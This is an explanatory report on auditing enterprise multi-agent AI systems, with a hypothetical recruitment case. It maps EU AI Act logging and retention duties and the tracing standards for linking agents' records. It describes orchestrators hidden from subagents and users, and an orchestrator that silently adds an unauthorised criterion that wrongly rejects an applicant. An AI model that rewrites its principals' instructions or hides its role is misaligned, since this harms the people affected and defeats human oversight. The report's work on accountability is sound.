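# Auditing Enterprise AI Systems in Which One Agent Directs Others: Records, Investigation and Liability

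## What an investigator must reconstruct when one AI agent directs others

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions, such as calling software or sending messages, with limited human direction. Some companies now run several agents together. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents (subagents) and combines their results. Auditing such a system means working out afterwards, from whatever records exist, what happened and why. Usually someone has suffered harm, and a regulator, a court or the company itself wants to know who decided what, on whose authority and with what information.

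Reconstructing what happened is largely a matter of keeping good records when only one agent is involved, but it gets harder with several. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, point out that the information needed to explain an outcome is scattered across the agents that took part, and that no single record holds all of it.

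### How an orchestrated system runs

Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model cannot open a database or send an email by itself, so surrounding software, called the harness, turns its output into actions and returns the results to it. The agent repeats this loop of planning, acting and observing until it finishes or something stops it. The programs it can call, such as a database or a mail service, are its tools.

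An orchestrator is an agent whose tools include other agents. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype for a mine's control centre in which the orchestrator does no analysis itself. Its subagents are listed as tools, each with a name (one is "ask_oee_agent", for a measure of equipment effectiveness), a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. When an operator sends a request, the orchestrator's model reads the descriptions, splits the request into parts and calls the subagents it needs.

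The orchestrator then writes the subagents' instructions, which an investigator should examine closely. A subagent often receives a version of the user's request rewritten by the orchestrator's model, and the rewriting can change the meaning. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary travel assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and the class of seat. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and books a business-class flight from the wrong city, even though no message in the exchange is false.

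The orchestrator may also choose which documents, which earlier results and how much of the conversation each subagent receives. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that subagents generally cannot see the full task. A subagent given a distorted instruction therefore often has nothing to compare it with. The paper adds that an agent typically accepts a flawed input from another agent as a valid premise, where a human colleague might query it.

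Information is also lost when a subagent reports back to the main agent. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and returns only 50 to 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) to the main agent. This is designed to keep the main agent's working text short, but it leaves the material behind the answer only with the subagent, where it is lost unless someone has arranged to keep it.

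Finally, the orchestrator collects the results, edits them into one answer and passes that to the user or to a tool that acts on it. It may check the results first. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 recorded talks by practitioners and found a recurring design in which a coordinating agent interprets the goal, allocates the tasks and validates the work. Giving one agent all of those jobs is a weakness because, if it misread the goal at the start, it may well check the results against the same misreading.

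Companies build these systems for themselves less often than the talk about them suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and reported that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026. The main exception was coding assistants, which send out subagents to work in parallel. Software that can work this way is easier to find. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) classified 70 agent-system projects and found an orchestrator with workers in 13 of them, and a deeper hierarchy, in which subagents may have subagents of their own, in another 9. Twenty-one supported only a single agent. These are counts of designs, so they don't show how many businesses rely on them. A company can also acquire an orchestrator as part of a product it buys.

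Many deployed agents also follow steps that their developers set in advance. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 deployments in depth and found that 16 worked this way. This makes an investigator's job easier because much of the plan is in the source code. When an orchestrator makes a new plan for each request, the plan exists only in the record of that run.

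### The recruitment case

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, a recruitment product, already uses one agent to direct others. *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn's success with AI agents* (Plumb, 2025) describes a supervisor agent through which all communication passes. It takes the role's requirements from the recruiter and gives context to a sourcing agent, which looks for candidates and returns them with reasons they might fit. Fortune's *No one can clearly define an AI agent* (2025) named Siemens, Verizon and SAP among the product's early customers.

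The running example from here on is invented, and the vendor in it is not LinkedIn. An employer advertises a vacancy and receives 400 applications. It screens them with a recruitment system that it bought from a vendor. The vendor runs the orchestrator on its own servers, and a third company supplies the language model. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, would treat the vendor as the system's provider and the employer as its deployer, with different duties.)

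The recruiter asks for candidates with "five years' experience". The orchestrator instructs the subagent that scores applications to require five years without a break. Applicant 217 has five years' experience, but it was interrupted by parental leave that ended only recently, so the scoring subagent rejects the application. The recruiter sees only a shortlist of 40 names and approves it in 90 seconds.

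That is a little over two seconds per name. Reading the shortlist slowly and carefully would not have helped Applicant 217, who was one of the 360 people missing from it.

These facts don't show where the words "without a break" came from. The model may have generated them as a plausible reading of the request. An engineer at the vendor may have written a preference for unbroken employment into the orchestrator's standing instructions months earlier. Or the condition may have carried over from another vacancy. The same VentureBeat article by Plumb reports that LinkedIn's supervisor agent can keep a long-term memory of users' preferences, and an orchestrator with such a memory could apply one manager's preferences to another manager's search. Different people would have to explain the rejection in each case, even though the rejection itself would look the same.

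### From whom the orchestrator is hidden

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports an experiment on how a concealed coordinator affects the agents under it. Fukui writes that in most deployed systems, neither the subagents nor the end users typically know that an orchestrator exists. Messages are filtered, redistributed or edited with no sign of who did it. Fukui gives no count to support "most", and also claims that this is becoming the default design for enterprises, based on figures from the market-research firm Gartner that fit poorly with what Reid and colleagues heard from companies. The practice does exist, though, and its effect on the evidence depends on who is unaware of the orchestrator.

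The end user, here a recruiter, deals with one text box and one list. When the recruiter clicks "approve", the system's log (its automatic, time-stamped record of events) gains an entry. That entry is evidence only that a person accepted 40 names, though it looks like a human decision on 400 applicants. The log contains no human response to the altered criterion. The recruiter never saw it, so could not object at the time and cannot testify about it later.

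An orchestrator can be just as invisible to its own subagents. In the software framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents, an agent calls another agent as it would call any tool, and the called agent cannot tell whether the caller was an agent or a human. If the vendor built its system this way, the scoring subagent's records might contain the instruction to require unbroken employment without identifying who wrote it, and an investigator could easily mistake it for the recruiter's own. The investigator can often still trace the instruction to its source, because the caller's side of the exchange may still exist. *Orchestral AI* stresses that developers can follow the coordination in the code and in ordinary debugging output.

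The employer is in a worse position because it has only the request that went into the vendor's system and the shortlist that came out. Any record of what happened in between is on someone else's servers. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying that agent, and count the arrangement as one the organisation governs. That may be reasonable for managing risk, but it seems to overstate the organisation's access to evidence. A right to demand the orchestrator's instructions is of little use if the vendor deleted them last month, or if the employer never learned that there was an orchestrator. The vendor may have a similar problem, since it depends on the model company for anything that only the model company recorded.

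Regulators and courts depend on what the parties hand over. If the vendor's documents describe the product as a ranking tool, an official may ask for the ranking scores and get a truthful answer that fully meets the request but leaves out the step where the criterion changed. The official has no independent way to judge whether the file is complete. Full access does not guarantee an explanation either. Guerin and colleagues cite a 2026 forensic analysis of deployed systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In those systems, investigators often could not tell from the production logs alone which tool an agent had called, with what inputs and on which server.

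### Auditability, accountability and liability

A system is auditable if someone can later reconstruct what happened. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what happened and, where possible, put it right. Liability means that someone must pay or face a legal sanction. Any of these can exist without the others.

Suppose the vendor kept a complete trace, meaning all the records of the task, with each step linked to the step that caused it. Anyone reading it can see that the orchestrator added "without a break". But the orchestrator ran under a service account that several teams shared, and no one at the vendor or the employer was in charge of how it worded criteria. The events can therefore be audited, but nobody is accountable for them. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which finds the agent that produced the outcome, from principal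 attribution, which finds whoever authorised that agent to act. They list shared credentials as one reason principal attribution can fail after causal attribution has succeeded, and their remedy is a named owner for each agent.

In the reverse case, there is accountability but almost no auditability. The employer has made its head of recruitment answerable for every shortlist, but the vendor has kept no instructions. When Applicant 217 complains, the head of recruitment has to respond, and can apologise and order a fresh review, but cannot say why the system rejected the application.

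Liability is a separate question from whether a company can explain what happened. Where the law imposes strict liability, a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone there was at fault, and sometimes without learning exactly how the harm came about. A company with a perfect record of a decision and a manager ready to explain it can still owe nothing if the decision was unfair or foolish but broke no law.

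### The questions for the record

For Applicant 217, an investigator needs a record good enough to answer five questions.

1. Who asked? The recruiter typed the request, but for whom, and in what exact words? The record has to preserve "five years' experience" as the recruiter wrote it, separately from every later paraphrase.

2. Who changed the criterion? Finding the message in which "without a break" first appears identifies the orchestrator. The investigator must then go behind that message, to the standing instructions, any stored preferences and the version of the model in use that day.

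3. Under what authority? An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works, and authority should pass from the principal through the orchestrator and subagents to the tool that acts. Lawyers and engineers can examine that sequence of grants, the delegation chain, link by link. Did the employer allow the vendor's system to interpret job criteria, or only to apply them? If the contract and the settings are silent, the orchestrator made a choice that no one clearly gave it.

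4. Who knew? The recruiter knew the request. The scoring subagent had the altered instruction and the application in front of it, but perhaps not the recruiter's words. The orchestrator had both versions of the criterion in its working text, and it is quite possible that no human being ever had both. An investigator also has to ask what the vendor's staff knew in general, for instance whether earlier customers had complained about career gaps.

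5. Who could have stopped it? Pan and colleagues found that companies commonly rely on people as the final check on what agents produce, and the recruiter formally held that position. But someone reviewing a shortlist can remove a candidate who should not be on it and cannot restore one whose name never appears. A sample of rejected applications on the same screen would have given the recruiter some chance. The vendor's engineers had a better one, since they could have had the system compare each instruction with the recruiter's request before any scoring began.

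## Working out what the EU AI Act requires to be logged, and by whom

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU law that comes closest to requiring such a record. It imposes logging duties only for high-risk AI systems and divides those duties between the provider and the deployer. A company therefore has to work out whether its system is high-risk and which role it has before it can tell what it must log. The Act also covers providers and deployers based outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

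In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It rewrote parts of the article on suppliers and postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) incorporates the changes into the full text of the Act.

### Whether the system is high-risk

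An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I (a medical device, say), or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Employment is the fourth area, and its first entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the system that rejected Applicant 217 starts out on the list.

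A system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human to the process does not change the purpose, so the recruiter's approval of the shortlist does not affect the class. Under the draft, a provider also cannot rely on terms of service that forbid high-risk uses if its examples and advertising promote them. If the provider's documents present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended.

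Article 6(3) then offers a way out. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system is intended only to

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of something a human has already completed,
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

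The vendor in the recruitment case would probably rely on the last of these and argue that its product only does preparatory work for the recruiter. The draft guidelines accept this for general background material, such as references to the relevant law, but not for output that makes a recommendation or evaluation in a particular case. A shortlist of 40 names out of 400 makes a recommendation about each of the 400. The guidelines also say that scoring or ranking inputs is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task.

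A system that profiles people also cannot use the exemption, whatever its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, a definition the Act takes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It is hard to argue that a subagent whose job is to score applications for suitability does not do this. The vendor might still say that a filter on years of experience is like simply sorting people by age, sex or height, which the draft guidelines accept is not necessarily profiling.

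A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and must register the system in an EU database. An investigator who is told that a hiring tool "isn't high-risk" should ask for that documentation first.

### Whether several agents count as one system

A vendor with an orchestrator and subagents could also argue that each agent is a separate AI system. It might say that one subagent turns CVs into structured data, which the Act's recitals give as an example of a narrow procedural task, and that the orchestrator only passes requests along. On that view, only the scoring subagent is high-risk and the logging duties cover only its records, which may not show who wrote the instruction about unbroken employment.

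The European Commission rejects this in its draft. It treats several AI systems as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The draft expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed material into the decision. The CV-reading subagent fails that test because the scoring subagent uses its output. The orchestrator fails it even more clearly because it supplied the criterion.

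If that view holds, the exchange between the orchestrator and the scoring subagent takes place inside one high-risk system, and it is much harder to argue that the Act's traceability requirement doesn't cover that exchange.

One passage in the draft goes further than the rest by denying the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the parts serve a high-risk purpose together. On a literal reading, a subagent that only books interview rooms would lose an exemption just because an orchestrator calls it. A narrower reading that keeps the condition fits better with what the draft says about separable components, and the final text may settle which reading is correct.

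That final text appears not to have been published by the start of December 2026. Article 6(5) required guidelines by 2 February 2026, and the European Commission published the draft on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), which warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expected. A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the scheduled date for adoption. Adoption would not make the guidelines binding, as the Commission acknowledges, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. A vendor could still argue in court for counting its agents separately, but national regulators are likely to follow the Commission's opposing reading, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not limit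 a system to one model or one agent.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

In the recruitment case, the roles are easy to assign. The vendor is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The company that supplies the language model is a supplier to the provider, not a provider or deployer of this system, though it has separate duties under the Act as the maker of a general-purpose model.

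These roles can shift. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, by doing any of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market (a contract may allocate the duties differently);
- making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk;
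- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that presents the vendor's product to applicants under its own brand should therefore read its contract carefully. It can be harder to tell whether the employer has made a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check, before sale, that the system meets the requirements), and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If the employer types "prefer unbroken employment" into a preferences box that the vendor designed and assessed, it has probably not made a substantial modification. If it adds its own subagent to search applicants' social media and send the results to the scoring subagent, it probably has.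 In cases between these two, the answer depends on what the vendor's assessment covered, and the employer may never have seen that assessment.

The change of purpose is perhaps the easiest to make without noticing. Suppose the employer never bought a recruitment product, and a manager told its general office assistant, which directs subagents, to screen the 400 applications. The employer may have turned a system that was not high-risk into one that is, and so become its provider. But if the assistant's vendor advertised it for every kind of office work and never clearly excluded hiring, the Commission's draft guidelines would make the assistant high-risk, and the vendor its provider, from the start. The wording of a sales page could therefore determine which company had to build the logging. Investigators should save copies of the vendor's website and terms as they stood at the date of purchase.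 The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may help with such cases.

When a company becomes the provider in this way, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help it. As amended, the article specifies technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing, all subject to the protection of trade secrets. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that no one should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a warning would have the provider's duties, including the duty to ensure that the system can log events, even though the orchestrator runs on someone else's servers and the employer has no right to inspect it.

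Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes it builds in. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Tools and components other than general-purpose models are exempt if their makers offer them to the public under a free and open-source licence. The European Parliament and Council made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

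The vendor can use this agreement to obtain logging information that only the model company records. At a minimum, it would want the exact version of the model that answered each request, an identifier linking the model company's record to the vendor's, and a set period for which the model company will keep its record. The Act requires the agreement to be sufficient for compliance but doesn't specify any of these items, so the parties have to work them out. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

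Article 25(4) governs the vendor's relationship with its suppliers but not its relationship with the employer. This omission matters a good deal when determining who holds the logs.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12(1) requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must design the system to meet this requirement. Because the recording has to be automatic, a note that a recruiter writes afterwards does not satisfy it. The system must be able to record events for as long as it operates, but this paragraph doesn't require anyone to keep each entry for that long.

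Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so the logging must capture events relevant to three aims.

Purpose (a) is to identify situations that may lead the system to present a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights, or that may lead to a substantial modification. An orchestrator adding a condition that tends to exclude people returning from parental leave appears to be such a situation. The condition appears in the orchestrator's instruction, which is a reason to log that instruction. But the vendor could log only the scores and outcomes, and argue that a jump in rejections among people with career gaps would show up in the statistics. Those records would arguably be enough to identify the situation, but not who created it.

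(b) The logs must facilitate post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing review of how its system performs once customers are using it. The vendor therefore needs to be able to compare runs across customers. If the orchestrator tightened a "five years' experience" requirement in the same way for 30 employers, no single employer could see the pattern.

(c) Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation according to the vendor's instructions for use, and to tell the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

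The Act sets these aims but leaves the provider to choose the records that would achieve them. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, states that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. It suggests, for example, detecting drift for aim (b) and using an identifier for each run to reconstruct how a model was produced. None of the three aims is to explain a decision to the person it affected or to help a court decide who should pay. A log that meets them may also answer the five questions about Applicant 217, but the vendor can comply with Article 12 without designing the log to do so.

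Paragraph 3 sets minimum log content for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result. It sets no minimum for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking or the other uses in Annex III. If a similar rule covered hiring, the log would have to name the recruiter who approved the shortlist, but it wouldn't have to contain the orchestrator's instruction.

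Article 12 does not mention subagents, orchestrators, messages between agents or tool calls. It also does not mention tamper-evidence (a way to detect whether someone has altered the log), though vendors of logging products often say or imply that it does. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a product page, lists the article's requirements and then offers to meet them with immutable audit traces that use hash chaining and signatures (cryptographic methods for revealing later changes). The page does not claim that the Act requires these methods, but a hurried buyer could easily think it does. Buyers should know that Article 12 does not expressly require tamper-evidence, though it can be well worth having for other reasons, chiefly that an opponent in court will ask whether the log is genuine.

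### Six months, for whoever controls the log

Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, to the extent that those logs are under its control. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

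Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. Documentation of how the provider meant the system to work can therefore survive many years longer than the records of what the system did.

The recruitment case shows how this falls out when each company controls a different part of the record.

| Record | Who controls it | Duty to keep it |
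|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's request, the shortlist and the approval, where the product stores or exports them on the employer's side | Employer | Article 26(6): at least six months |
| The orchestrator's instruction to the scoring subagent, and the scores of the 360 rejected applicants | Vendor | Article 19: at least six months, if the system logged them |
| The system's design, and its standing instructions if the technical documentation includes them | Vendor | Article 18: ten years after the system went on the market |
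| Anything that only the model company recorded | Model company | None under Articles 19 or 26(6); only what its agreement with the vendor provides |

The employer can comply fully with Article 26(6) and still have no record that mentions "without a break". The Act lets an authority demand the vendor's logs but gives the employer no equivalent right. Article 13(3)(f) does require the instructions for use to describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that allow deployers to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the product has no such mechanism for the orchestrator's messages, there is none to describe.

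The employer could try to argue that neighbouring provisions imply a right of access. Article 13(1) requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and a shortlist is difficult to interpret without knowing the criterion behind it. Aim (c) of Article 12 also supports access, since the employer cannot monitor the system without seeing what it does. These are decent arguments for showing the employer the criterion the system applied, but not for handing over the full exchange between agents. No court has yet considered them.

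The Act also does not define "control". A vendor that rents its servers from a cloud company presumably still controls the logs on them. It is less clear whether a vendor controls records held by the model company if it may request them under a contract but cannot retrieve them itself. A provider might therefore be able to narrow its duty under Article 19 by arranging for others to hold unfavourable records. Article 12 limits this risk because the provider must still supply a system capable of the required logging. If the design put the records of every significant event out of the provider's reach, it would be hard to defend as offering an appropriate level of traceability.

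Logs may also be deleted before anyone complains. Suppose that the scoring subagent rejects Applicant 217 on 1 March 2028. In October, the applicant learns that the employer interviewed people with less experience, and complains. If the vendor keeps logs for exactly six months, it deleted the relevant ones in early September. The vendor can argue that it did nothing wrong. The applicant can answer that six months is only a minimum, and that a period "appropriate" to a hiring system must allow for the time in which rejected candidates may bring claims. The applicant's reading seems better, but data protection law weighs against keeping the logs longer, because they contain personal data about 400 people.

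Before buying, the employer's practical remedy is to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to record the instructions that pass between agents, export them on request, keep them for a stated period and suspend deletion as soon as anyone complains. The Act doesn't oblige the vendor to agree to these terms.

### When the duties begin

None of these logging and retention duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

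Older systems get a further concession under the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that puts its recruitment system on the market in 2026 and then leaves the design unchanged could therefore stay outside Articles 12 and 19 well after December 2027. This exemption may not last long in practice, because a system built on another company's language model rarely goes long without changes. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so replacing the model or adding a subagent might be enough to bring the system under the Act, depending on what the original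 assessment anticipated.

If the rejection of Applicant 217 happened today, in December 2026, neither the vendor nor the employer would have broken any logging duty in the AI Act, even if no log existed. The investigator would have to rely on the contract and on other laws.

### The missing standards

The Act's drafters left Article 12 general because they expected technical standards to supply the detail. The European standards bodies develop harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

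Two documents matter for logging. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the Act. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies, covers only the logging of AI systems, including the capabilities a logging system needs and how to structure information about events. Roughly, the European document is meant to set out what compliance with the Act requires, and the international one to provide a common technical method. Together they would have to clarify what "level of traceability" means in Article 12(2) and specify which categories of event belong in a log. For a system with an orchestrator, the category to look for is delegation, in which one agent instructs another. If an instruction counts as an event, the words "without a break" belong in the log, and the vendor can no longer argue that scores and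 outcomes are enough.

Providers cannot yet rely on either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development. That standard is of some use in the recruitment case, because Article 17 requires the vendor's quality system to set out the responsibilities of management and staff, and nobody at the vendor was responsible for how the orchestrator worded criteria. It doesn't specify what the vendor should log. A vendor can work from the drafts in the meantime, but the final versions may differ, and following a draft doesn't give it the presumption of compliance.

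### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Some lawyers doubt that better standards would be enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways no one can trace. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes over time even though no one has released a new version. This may happen, for example, because the agent accumulates memories of users' preferences or because the model company updates the underlying model.

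The text of the Act partly supports this argument. Before selling a system, a provider must show that the system meets the requirements. Article 15 requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life. An unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification, and Article 12 requires logging that helps identify situations that may lead to one. If the provider cannot tell whether, when or why the system's behaviour changed, it cannot show that the system now rejecting applicants is the one it assessed.

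The reply to the drift argument is that agents fall under the existing rules like any other AI system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents are not a separate category, that the Act's definitions are sufficient to cover them, and that the high-risk requirements apply when an agent's use is high-risk. The same page describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. This reply is incomplete because it establishes that the rules apply to agents but leaves open whether a drifting agent can satisfy them.

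The Act itself provides a better answer, because it clearly allows for systems that change. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider determined in advance, and Article 15 has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after sale. Drift alone therefore does not rule out compliance. The argument depends on the drift being "untraceable", and how far behaviour can be traced depends partly on what the provider decides to record. Suppose the orchestrator took the phrase "without a break" from its memory of another manager's search. If the vendor saved the contents of that memory at the start of each run, an investigator could find the entry, date it and see which earlier search produced it.

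This does not resolve every case. A model company may alter its model without changing the product name, and the vendor would then see different behaviour with no recorded cause, unless their agreement requires the company to give notice. Even a complete history of changes to a model or a memory may not explain why the orchestrator interpreted one request differently from another. The argument is convincing for agents that truly cannot be traced, and a provider would have trouble defending selling one for use in hiring, but it does not show that all agents are unlawful in high-risk uses.

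### Record duties outside the high-risk class

If the same orchestrator wrote advertisements instead of screening applicants, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) would not apply to it, but other laws might. The GDPR applies to any system that processes personal data, including the recruitment system, whether or not it is high-risk. Its accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires the organisation that decides why and how to process the data to be able to demonstrate compliance, and Article 30 requires a written record of processing activities. That record describes kinds of processing and their purposes, so it would not contain the orchestrator's instruction. If a decision with significant effects is solely automated, the person concerned can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Applicant 217 has a reasonable case for asking, because no human appears to have read the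 application. The GDPR sets no minimum period for keeping logs and forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

Financial record-keeping rules are much more concrete than the AI Act's. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, firms must record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and keep them for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. High-frequency traders must store time-sequenced records of every order they place, including cancellations. The AI Act requires financial institutions to keep their AI logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

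Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the EU AI Act, the framework is written specifically for agents, including several working together, and does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. It recommends that organisations assess and limit what an agent can do before deploying it, make named people accountable for it, and test and monitor it in use. The framework is voluntary, so a vendor that kept no record of its orchestrator's instructions would face no penalty under it.

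## Choosing which events to record and where to record them

The AI Act leaves the contents of the log largely to the provider, so the vendor in the recruitment case has to choose what to record. A typical compliance checklist won't help it much. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in a company's compliance with the Act, looks for six fields in a log: an identifier for the AI system, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an identifier for the operator, and risk flags. The vendor could fill in all six for the run that rejected Applicant 217, with the recruiter's request as the input, the shortlist as the output and the recruiter as the operator. The log still wouldn't contain the words "without a break", because the orchestrator wrote them between the input and the output.

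To capture that point, the vendor needs a record of every step and a way to link the steps together.

### How a trace links the steps

Engineers worked out how to link records for ordinary web services before agents became common. Every record in a trace carries three identifiers. The task identifier is the same on all records of one task. Each step, which engineers call a span, has its own step identifier. The parent identifier is the step identifier of whatever caused the step. Timestamps can't replace the parent identifier because, if the system scores 400 applications in parallel, hundreds of steps overlap and their order doesn't show which instruction led to which rejection.

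These identifiers have to travel with the work. A widely used format for this is W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the main standards body for the web. It defines a short header, called traceparent, that software attaches to each request it sends. The header contains a 32-character task identifier, a 16-character parent identifier and a flag that indicates whether the caller may have recorded its side. In the recruitment case it would work like this:

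1. The recruiter submits the request. The vendor's software generates a random task identifier and records the request as the first step.
2. The orchestrator calls the scoring subagent. The harness gives this call a step identifier and sends it in the header as the parent identifier, next to the task identifier.
3. The subagent's harness keeps the task identifier, records the orchestrator's call as its parent, and gives each of its own steps a new identifier.
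4. The subagent marks application 217 as rejected in the applicant database. That request carries the same task identifier, with the subagent's step as the parent.

An investigator can then start at the database entry and follow the parents back to the recruiter. The language model doesn't handle the identifiers, so it can't fail to pass one on or make one up.

*Trace Context* covers web requests. For tool calls, the Model Context Protocol specifies that the same header values go in a message field called "_meta". When announcing a release candidate in July, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that fixing these names lets a trace follow a call from the application through the tool's server to whatever that server calls next, and appear as a single tree. Without this, the agent's side and the tool's side produce two unconnected traces.

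Traces still break when a system along the way loses the identifiers or restarts the trace, which W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) describes as a frequent problem. Some restarts are deliberate, since *Trace Context* lets a service start a fresh trace for privacy reasons. If the model company does that, the vendor's trace stops at the call to the model.

Sampling causes a different kind of gap, because many companies record only some traces, perhaps one in 100. That is enough to find a slow server, but for Applicant 217 it would mean a 99% chance that the vendor had no trace of the vacancy. *ComplianceAtlas* rightly counts logging by sample alone as a compliance gap. The vendor also can't assume that a service it calls has recorded its side of the exchange, because the flag in the header is only a recommendation.

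The 2021 version of *Trace Context* was still W3C's current recommendation in August 2026. When W3C wrote the charter, a second version and a companion standard, Baggage, had become candidate recommendations. The working group had expected to finish the second version by the end of 2025. Baggage would let software pass along custom properties, such as a vacancy number. The traceparent header identifies requests, not people, and W3C forbids putting personal information in it. The records themselves therefore have to link a step to Applicant 217.

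### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out by default

The header links records but doesn't determine what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share, is developing common names for that content. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations for creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. The record of an invocation can include the agent's name, identifier and version, the number of input and output tokens, the model requested and the model that produced the response. A vendor may request a model by its general name and get a particular dated version, and an investigator will want to know which version was used.

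The conventions, however, make a model's standing instructions and the messages sent to it "opt-in" fields, so their text is not recorded unless someone turns them on. A vendor that installs the standard software with its default settings will have proof that its orchestrator invoked the scoring subagent, along with the time, the model and the number of tokens. It will know the length of the input but not its wording. The phrase "without a break" would appear only as three or four more tokens in the count.

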